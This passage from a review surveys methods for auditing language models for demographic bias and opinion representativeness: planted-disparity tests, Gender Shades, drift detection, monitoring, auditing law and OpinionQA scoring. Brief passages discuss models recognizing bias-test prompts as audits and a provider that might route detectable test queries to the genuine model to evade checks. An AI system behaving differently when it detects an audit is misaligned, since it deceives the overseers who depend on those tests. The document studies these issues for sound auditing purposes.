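Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to find out how small a gap their method could detect. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. They estimated the two smallest, 0.10 and 0.05, at 0.08 and 0.03, but could not distinguish either estimate from zero. The ranking penalty in dispute is 0.067, so this test does not show that the audit would have detected it.

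The equivalence tests are better evidence. In such a test, the researcher chooses a margin in advance and checks whether the data exclude a gap that large. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's figures as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. Their first 150 sets of hiring applications were too few for rankings, so they added 600 more. Across all 750, Black and White applicants differed by 0.008 positions, and the data excluded a gap larger than 0.052 in either direction. For hiring ratings, the data excluded an advantage larger than 0.084 points. The researchers disclose that they decided to add the 600 sets after seeing the first estimate, but they had fixed the 0.067 margin before running the test.

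The study therefore rules out a ranking penalty against Black names in hiring of the size Lukk published. Lukk found that penalty for Asian claimants and found none for Black ones. Vohra and Ravikiran used the figure because it was Lukk's largest ranking gap, but the test they report compares Black with White names, so it does not rule out an equally large penalty against Asian applicants.

The study does not settle, for any group, whether the group signal changes lending or triage rankings. The smallest gaps it could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, about twice and more than three times the published penalty of 0.067. Detecting a gap of 0.067 would take roughly four times as many sets of applications in lending and 12 times as many in triage.

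The researchers also gave Lukk's original requests to their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than White ones, and Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher. Both gaps are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both could be due to chance. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the aid requests, but the study's data are not enough to identify what.

Lukk's ban on ties is another possible cause, since a model that must order identical applications has to choose arbitrarily. Some models gave ties anyway, and counting those as valid changed Lukk's Asian gap only from 0.067 to 0.065. But that check doesn't measure how often the models would have tied if Lukk had allowed it.

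### List position and recognition of the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. An audit that always listed the White applicant first could therefore report a larger penalty against the other groups than Lukk did, even if the model ignored names. The researchers prevented this by rotating the order so that each group appeared equally often in each place. The position effect was 0.094 standard deviations and the largest demographic gap in the rankings was 0.049, but the data are not enough to conclude that position matters more.

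They also tested whether models recognize an audit. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had received and asked it to identify the request's purpose, either by multiple choice or in its own words. They did this for four kinds of ranking prompt, including one in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, a comparison missing from Lukk's study.

| How the four applicants differed | Prompts with all tied | Identified as a bias test, multiple choice | Identified as a bias test, own words |
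|---|---|---|---|
| Race suggested by the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighborhood, with names from one group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race suggested by the name, and quality of the application | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality of the application, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The prompts in the last row involve no comparison between groups, yet the models labeled 74 percent of them bias tests when that was one of the options. The multiple-choice question evidently suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they almost never described a disguised audit as a bias test, so the disguise appears to work.

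The models tied applicants who differed in a hobby as consistently as applicants who differed in race. This weakens Lukk's argument that equal treatment in transparent prompts is specific to race and gender, although the two studies used different tasks. The researchers could not tell whether the models tied applicants because the applications were otherwise identical or because the prompt looked to the models like a bias test, since both were true of every such prompt. Under either explanation, a transparent ranking in which everyone ties does not show how a model would treat applicants whose qualifications differ.

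### Signals other than names

The null result covers only names, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether their models associated the names with the intended groups. Other signals can have different effects. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés that differed in names, titles, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Five models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated salaries. Average estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Race gaps varied more from model to model.

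Those versions changed more than the group signal, so the researchers ran a second experiment, with 300 résumés and four models, that paired male names, titles and pronouns with the female-coded words, and female ones with the male-coded words. With the coded words held fixed, male names, titles and pronouns raised salary estimates by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three of the four models when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but raised them in only one model when told to act as a senior expert. The male-coded words raised estimates in every case. Much of the original gap therefore came from the coded words rather than from the names, titles and pronouns.

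The surrounding text can also change the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic hiring context produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favor of Black and female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, when recruitment models were given explicit group labels, inclusive language in a job advertisement led some to favor non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to disadvantage them. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without realistic hiring context or either kind of language.

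However, stating a group outright does not always produce a gap. Young and Matthews tested both names and explicit labels in pain care, using 17 models in 24 configurations. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On 50 cases written by a clinician, they could exclude a gap of more than a quarter of a point in pain ratings for 237 of 238 comparisons. Their opioid results were less precise. For nine of 238 comparisons, they could not exclude a gap of 10 percentage points in how often the model offered opioids. The models considered one patient at a time, so these results do not show how they would rank patients in triage.

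### Checks that make a result credible

An auditor should test the formats and settings that people will use, because a result from one configuration may not carry over to another. In Young and Matthews's study, the share of responses that recommended the high opioid dose for the same White male patients ranged from 6 to 93 percent across configurations. One model changed its pain rating in 35 percent of repeats of an identical prompt, so a similar rate of change after switching the names would not be evidence of bias.

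Planted disparities should be as small as the effect in dispute. Recovering a gap of 0.50 shows that the analysis works, but not that it can detect a gap of 0.067.

Groups must also be balanced in every subset of the data, as a mistake in Vohra and Ravikiran's study shows. To test whether wording mattered, they repeated part of the hiring experiment with new instructions, and one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. But their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96 points, while the ones paired with White names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the apparent effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points. An audit of opinions can go wrong in the same way if it compares a model with different groups on different sets of questions.

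## Outside audits of deployed services

People usually use a language model through a chatbot or app, to which the company has added standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, web search and often a memory of earlier conversations. Any of these can alter an answer, so the product may behave differently from the same model in a laboratory test. An outside audit of the product measures their combined effect. If the auditors publish the result, they can also see whether the company responds. But the company can change the product during the audit, and the law may limit what the auditors can do.

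### Gender Shades, before and after publication

In the best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. In April and May 2017 they submitted the portraits to services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

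All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. The European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately. These were similar in resolution and included people of all skin types. Among them, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women and made no other errors.

The auditors told the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Kairos and Amazon.

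| Service | Darker-skinned women misclassified, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men misclassified, 2017 | Same group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |

The audit probably prompted at least some of the improvement, since Microsoft and IBM both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But the comparison does not prove that publicity caused the improvement. Nobody knows how Kairos and Amazon would have scored in 2017, so they may have improved too.

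The follow-up also shows why an outside measurement is useful. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found.

The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, they produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones.

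### Answers that depend on the user

A chatbot may answer the same question differently for different people. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations in 2024, and most of its competitors followed, according to Metaxa and Engler's 2026 Carnegie Endowment article, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it inferred. Without any such statements, its answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

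An auditor with a new account therefore measures only the default answers. A conservative who has used the service for a year may get answers closer to their own views, so the audit could overstate the distance between the product's answers and conservatives' views in daily use. But the chatbot would have adapted only to that user, so someone else asking about conservative opinion would not benefit.

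Personalization can also change from one release to the next. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two releases of Grok, xAI's model, in scripted conversations about abortion with users who stated their politics. Grok usually declined to take a position. When Grok 3 did take one, in February 2026, its average stance score was 9.24 with strongly liberal users and 1.90 with moderately conservative ones. With Grok 4.3, in July, the scores were 4.41 and 3.58, so most of the gap had disappeared. Each average comes from 20 to 50 replies, so the exact figures are uncertain.

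### Why a result expires

An audit's findings may not hold after the test dates, because companies replace models, edit system prompts and reroute requests, often without announcing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same both times, but in long conversations the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had flipped.

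Vasilyev (2026) tracked such changes daily in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic to score 40 actions of the last four US administrations from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Vasilyev sent all the requests through the ordinary chat interface, twice a day. The two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action, which measures random variation.

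Three changes during the month went well beyond that variation:

- Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service on September 27. The average size of the scores, ignoring their sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the chatbot's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. In the interface, the main sign of the change was a renamed option.
- Claude Sonnet 5 reported on six days that its training data ended in August 2026, instead of January. On those days it gave a score of zero to 4.6 percent of the actions, compared with 2.1 percent on other days, and its comments were 16 percent longer. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.
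- Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. Zero scores rose to 8 percent at one effort setting and 14 percent at the other, from no more than 2.5 percent at other times. Nothing in the interface or in the model's description of itself changed.

Vasilyev saw the data before choosing the five unusual Opus days, which exaggerates the contrast. But when Vasilyev compared all days before the new release with all days after it, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

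An auditor who gave Opus 5 an opinion survey on those five days would probably have found it more neutral, which would have changed its measured distance from any group with strong views. The broad pattern was more stable. All five configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order, and two different configurations gave the same action opposite signs in only 4.3 percent of same-day comparisons. Except for Mistral, a configuration's scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that usually separated different models on the same day. A month-old result may therefore still be a good guide to which side a chatbot favors, but it is a less reliable guide to how strongly the chatbot favors that side.

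The political direction of a model's answers can also shift over longer periods. Vasilyev cites a 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues, which found that the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. It found gradual drift and also sudden shifts, only some of which coincided with known updates.

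### Testing whether the model is still the same

Repeating a whole survey every day is expensive, so several teams have developed cheaper tests that only detect whether something has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" through its API, the interface that other programs use, and request one token in reply. They record the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers average them over many requests and compare two periods:

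*S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*a<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*|

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in each period, and *n* is the number of tokens. To judge whether *S* is larger than expected by chance, they shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and recalculate *S* each time.

In laboratory tests, the method could detect a model that had been trained for a single extra step. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices OpenAI charges for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

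Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, for over four months. Using a strict threshold, they flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. They flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly, and two others did not reply.

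A flagged change is a reason to repeat an audit, but it does not show that the model's opinions have shifted. New hardware can also trigger the test. The method works only where the provider reveals probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach did so.

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can compare the hosted version with a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize unusual test queries and send only those to the genuine model, so a test should not depend on specially constructed queries. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that such a test cannot identify the cause of any difference it finds.

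### The case for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that one-off audits are no longer enough and that researchers need systems that ask models the same questions every day or week. Their best argument is that a scholar in 2028 will have no way to find out what chatbots told voters in 2026 if nobody asked at the time.

Metaxa and Engler's main example is their own project, AI Watchman, which measures how often models refuse to answer. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes building the project's queries from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 appeared to refuse more often on content about Israel. The next month, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose, then returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler concede that these changes do not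 prove a link to company policy.

Chance is another possible explanation. A system that compares 421 topics every week makes nearly 22,000 comparisons a year for each model. At the 5 percent level, about 1,100 of those would be false alarms, so a rise that lasts one week is weak evidence.

Cost is the main obstacle. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Running 3,000 prompts a week with 20 repeats each takes 3.1 million queries a year for each model. An auditor who needs only the average over a topic could use fewer repeats and more prompts. Auditors also learn little about personalization from monitoring unless they include accounts with different histories.

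### Crowds as auditors

Auditors cannot think of every situation in which people use a product, so some ask the public for help. Consumer Reports' *New Paper*, which introduces a longer study of the law on auditing, describes collecting records from volunteers. The organization has done this to compare the insurance cost estimators that consumers see. Volunteers may be more likely than other people to already suspect a problem. That helps an auditor find problems, but the share of volunteers who report one is a poor estimate of how common the problem is.

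In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to find possible cases of bias and asked 500 people to judge which ones most deserved review. They had GPT-5.4 write scenarios based on everyday activities, then choose between two actions while playing each of 20 personas per group. In one scenario, 25 percent of the very conservative personas completed the census online, compared with all personas in every other political group.

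The atlas contains 506 scenarios in which groups differed significantly. In 48.6 percent of these, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice, an extreme case of flattening within a group. But when a scenario failed to produce a gap between groups, the software rewrote it up to three times to find one, a process that favors unanimous groups. The atlas therefore shows that such cases exist in many areas of life, but not how common they are. It also did not test any deployed product.

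The judges were American adults recruited and paid through Prolific, an online research platform. About 54 percent were White, 55 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, 45 percent were liberal and 23 percent were conservative. They made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases. When a comparison was repeated, they picked the same case 52.9 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Their combined choices still ranked 70 of the 306 cases they saw clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 if they had chosen at random.

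Participants gave higher priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases in which a whole group acted alike. They gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity, even though the model repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as unusually private. Some participants let such cases pass because the stereotype seemed realistic to them.

Who chooses to take part affects a ranking like this. A portrayal that offended mainly conservatives would probably rank lower than in a politically balanced sample. A larger sample from the same platform would not correct that, nor would it help non-binary people much, because they are a small share of any general sample and others can easily outvote them. An auditor who wants to know whether a portrayal harms a group needs to recruit enough of its members to report their judgments separately.

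### Legal risks and rights of access

In the United States, the 2020 ruling that discrimination audits do not violate the main anti-hacking law removed only part of the legal risk. According to Consumer Reports, companies' terms of service may still restrict testing, and auditors who obtain training data may infringe copyright. Even a weak claim can stop an auditor who cannot afford to go to court. Consumer Reports proposes safe harbors, which would protect good-faith researchers from liability in particular cases, along with changes to contract and copyright law. In August 2026, Metaxa and Engler were still urging legislators to enact such protections.

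The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers approved by a national regulator the right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. The act covers a chatbot in this way only if it belongs to a service that the European Commission has designated as very large. The companies that run these services must also pay for an independent audit every year, and Cen and Alur note that fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

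The EU's AI Act will require assessments of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, before they go on the market. Legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

### New York City's mandatory bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. Employers must use an independent auditor and publish a summary of the audit, and they can be fined up to $1,500 per violation.

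The central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of White applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The law requires employers to disclose the ratio but sets no minimum.

A yearly audit may also be too infrequent for a tool that relies on a hosted language model. If endpoints changed at random at the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues found, 58 percent of them would change at least once between audits.

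Few employers appear to publish audit reports or the notices that the law requires for job applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may still have been complying, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

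New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement by the city's consumer protection department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

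## Giving public opinion surveys to language models

To determine whose opinions a language model's answers resemble, an auditor needs a record of what the members of each group think, rather than an impact ratio. Opinion polls provide this record, and their multiple-choice questions are easy to turn into prompts.

### How OpinionQA scores a model

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls that the nonpartisan Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, race and family life, each with the answers of thousands of Americans. Pew also asked respondents about themselves, so the researchers could calculate how answers were distributed within each of 60 groups, defined by age, religion, income and nine other traits.

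They tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Four were base models and five were instruction-tuned. For each question the researchers did the following:

1. They wrote the question as a prompt, with lettered options in Pew's order, and named no group.
2. They obtained an answer distribution from the option probabilities, leaving out the option to refuse.
3. They compared this distribution with that of each group.

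The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how many options along, to turn it into the other. If *F*(*k*) is the share of answers on option *k* or any option before it, the distance between a model *m* and a group *g* on a question with *N* ordered options is

*W* = Σ<sub>*k*=1</sub><sup>*N*−1</sup> |*F<sub>m</sub>*(*k*) − *F<sub>g</sub>*(*k*)|

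The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, when all the model's answers are at one end of the scale and all the group's are at the other. The score for the question is therefore

1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

and a group's representativeness score is the average over all the questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Suppose a question has four options, and a model and two groups answer as follows:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance from model | Score |
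|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | | |
| Group A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| Group B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.933 |

The model's running totals over the first three options are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and group A's are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The gaps of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 add up to a distance of 1.00, so group A's score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Group B's totals are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70, which gives a distance of 0.20 and a score of about 0.93. On this question, the model underrepresents group A relative to group B.

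Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.667 and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. A measure that ignored order would give both models the same score.

The score also depends on how spread out the answers are. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, while a model that answers at random scores 0.9. A model can therefore give a group's most common answer to every question and still score lower than one that answers at random.

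### What the 2023 audit found

The models tested were available in early 2023, and all are now obsolete. None matched the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall population than any model was. Most models were about as far from the population's answers as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

OpenAI's tuned models did worse than its base models. The scores below, from the tables in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compare OpenAI's largest base model with its newest tuned model in the study.

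| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Attends services more than once a week | 0.784 | 0.689 |
| Never attends services | 0.782 | 0.700 |

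The base model was closest to moderates and people with low incomes, and the tuned model, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals and people with high incomes. But the tuned model was farther than the base model from every group in the table, including liberals, probably mainly because it rarely varied its answers. It typically gave more than 99 percent of the probability to one option, as it did for approval of Joe Biden. When the researchers replaced each group's answers with its most common answer, the tuned model closely matched liberals and moderates. It flattened liberals as a group by reproducing their typical opinion without their disagreements.

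The political lean also varied by subject. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion.

Santurkar and colleagues name four groups that all the models represented poorly: people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who attend religious services very often. The scores support this more strongly for some groups than for others. People aged 65 or over scored lowest of the four age groups in seven of the nine models, and widowed people scored lowest of the marital groups in seven. The most frequent worshippers scored lowest in five models, but people who never attend services scored slightly lower in the other four. Orthodox Christians scored lower than Mormons in at least seven models, although the paper does not list them among the poorly represented groups.

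Small religious groups may score low partly because the polls reached few of their members. If a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and the poll reached 25 of its members, sampling error alone would lower the score to about 0.92 on average for a model whose answers match the group's exactly. The effect is weaker for a model whose answers differ greatly from the group's.

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that base models resemble one another because they learned from the same internet writers, and that tuned models reflect the people who rated their answers. OpenAI had described the raters of an earlier system as mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. The researchers caution that OpenAI has not published who rated the answers for its commercial models.

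The raters could plausibly explain the shift toward liberals and people with high incomes, but they do not explain the low scores of older people. In davinci, which was trained without raters, people over 65 scored 0.025 lower than people under 30. In text-davinci-003, the gap was only 0.002.

### Whether tuning lowers the score

OpenAI did not build text-davinci-003 from davinci, so the two models differ in more than human feedback. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison with three pairs of newer models, each a base model and its tuned version. It used 59 questions from the OpinionQA poll on economic inequality.

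They used two elicitation methods, free text and stated percentages. For the free text, the model answered an interviewer, and a second model, which agreed with a human expert only moderately well, sorted the replies into Pew's four options. The researchers report average Wasserstein distances, which convert to OpinionQA's scale as follows:

| Model pair | Free text, base | Free text, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
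|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.848 | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.862 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.852 | 0.786 | 0.847 | 0.884 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.806. Two of the three tuned models scored worse than that when they answered in free text, because their replies were much too similar. But the two larger tuned models were better than their base models at estimating what people think. A researcher who used only one of these methods could therefore conclude that tuning either harms or improves representativeness, depending on the method.

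The averages cover seven versions of the task, six of which named a group such as Republicans or Protestants, so the averages do not measure default answers alone. The result comes from a single subject and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading companies do not release the base versions of their best models, so nobody outside those companies can repeat the comparison on them.

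### Comparing models with countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about their beliefs since 1981. The team worked at Anthropic and tested one of the company's own models.

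Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. To calculate it for a model's distribution *P* and a country's distribution *Q*, they average the two to get *M*, then measure how far each is from that average:

score = 1 − √(½ Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*m<sub>i</sub>*) + ½ Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* log(*q<sub>i</sub>*/*m<sub>i</sub>*))

With base-2 logarithms, this measure gives groups A and B in the earlier example scores of 0.61 and 0.89. The ranking is the same as before, but the measure ignores the order of the options, and its values can't be compared with OpinionQA's.

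The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were far more one-sided than those of any country shown. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

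Durmus and colleagues suspect that the mostly English training data and North American raters caused the pattern. To their surprise, the amount of training on human feedback made little difference to whose opinions the model matched, which is further reason to doubt that raters explain every gap.

The tilt toward rich Western countries has persisted in later models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used OpinionQA's score to compare models' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Although it is a Chinese model, its answers were not especially close to those of people in China.

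A country can score low simply because its people's opinions are unusual. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues also calculated how close the average human answer was to each country's answers. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the human average did. It matched some other rich countries better than the human average did, but most countries worse. Chile scored high, but the human average was even closer to Chilean opinion than the model was.

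Liu and colleagues used stated percentages, so their scores show whose opinions a model treats as typical. They also found that asking in a country's own language usually improved the match, contrary to the 2023 result. For example, GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 when they asked in Chinese. The two studies' results could differ because of the newer models or the elicitation method.

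*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) reports that three models designed for Indian languages, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda, gave answers to GlobalOpinionQA that were closer to American than to Indian opinion. The other models of this kind in the study leaned neither way.

### Groups within European countries

A national average hides differences between, say, rich and poor Swedes. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with individual people instead. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, and grouped the respondents by country and by 15 other traits.

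They tested ten model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each configuration 47 questions on values and opinions in English, repeating each question 20 times, and kept its most common answer to each question. They excluded eight questions from the main analysis because at least one configuration never answered them.

For a question with *R* options, a model's score for one person is 1 − |*a* − *b*| / *R*, where *a* is the person's answer and *b* is the model's. The researchers average this over questions and then over the members of a group. No model can score 1 for a group whose members disagree, so these scores are lower than OpinionQA's and can't be compared with them. The scores averaged over everyone ranged from 0.581 to 0.745.

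A model can raise such a score by choosing the middle of the scale. If respondents are spread evenly over five options, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76, while one that always answers 1 scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest overall score, often chose the midpoint. The gaps between groups are more informative than the overall score, and Wightman and colleagues found that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not explain the main gaps.

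| Trait | Highest score | Lowest score | Gap, averaged over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Religious denomination | Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| View of household income | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Gender | Women | Men | 0.010 |

On a five-option question, a gap of 0.090 is a little under half the distance between adjacent options. The country gap is the largest partly because it is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among 30 countries. The traits also overlap, so the gaps in the table do not separate the effect of religion from that of country. For example, many of Europe's Eastern Orthodox Christians, who scored nearly as low as Muslims, live in countries such as Bulgaria.

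Scores also rose with education, and religious people scored lower than people who were not religious. Both patterns resemble those Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's tuned models. On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest Europeans least well, but the age pattern differed considerably between models, so whether older people are underrepresented depends on the model. The 15 traits do not include marital status, so the study does not test whether models still represent widowed people poorly.

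To compare country with the other traits more fairly, the researchers measured how much of the variation in individual scores each could predict. Country alone accounted for 7 to 28 percent, depending on the model, which was about as much as all 15 other traits together, or more. Together, country and the other traits accounted for 28 to 43 percent. Each therefore predicts some variation that the other doesn't, and more than half of the variation is left unexplained.

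Wightman and colleagues tested whether the gaps between countries arise because some countries have more graduates or more religious people. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of traits, and the gaps hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

The choice of questions mattered more. In 21 of the survey's questions, respondents rate how much they are like a person with particular values, such as wanting to be rich or caring about tradition. On these questions alone, country predicted much less for most of the models. The full set also covers trust in institutions, European unification, gay rights and climate change, on which national politics and media probably have more influence. An audit that asks about politics will tend to find gaps between countries. If it asks about personal values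 instead, relatively more of the gaps will be between groups within a country.

### Whether a model should mirror public opinion

All these scores measure distance from a group's answers, but researchers disagree about whether developers should try to reduce that distance. Liu and colleagues come closest to saying they should. Since no model can match every country at once, they propose the average human answer as the ideal goal. Others give reasons to worry about a poor match without setting a target. Durmus and colleagues warn that a model that favors certain opinions could make people's beliefs more uniform, and Wightman and colleagues warn that general-purpose models could reinforce the values of already privileged people.

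These are good reasons to measure the gaps but weaker reasons to aim for the average, because surveys can't determine how the average should be weighted. Counting every country equally gives Uruguay as much influence as India, while counting every person equally lets a few populous countries dominate.

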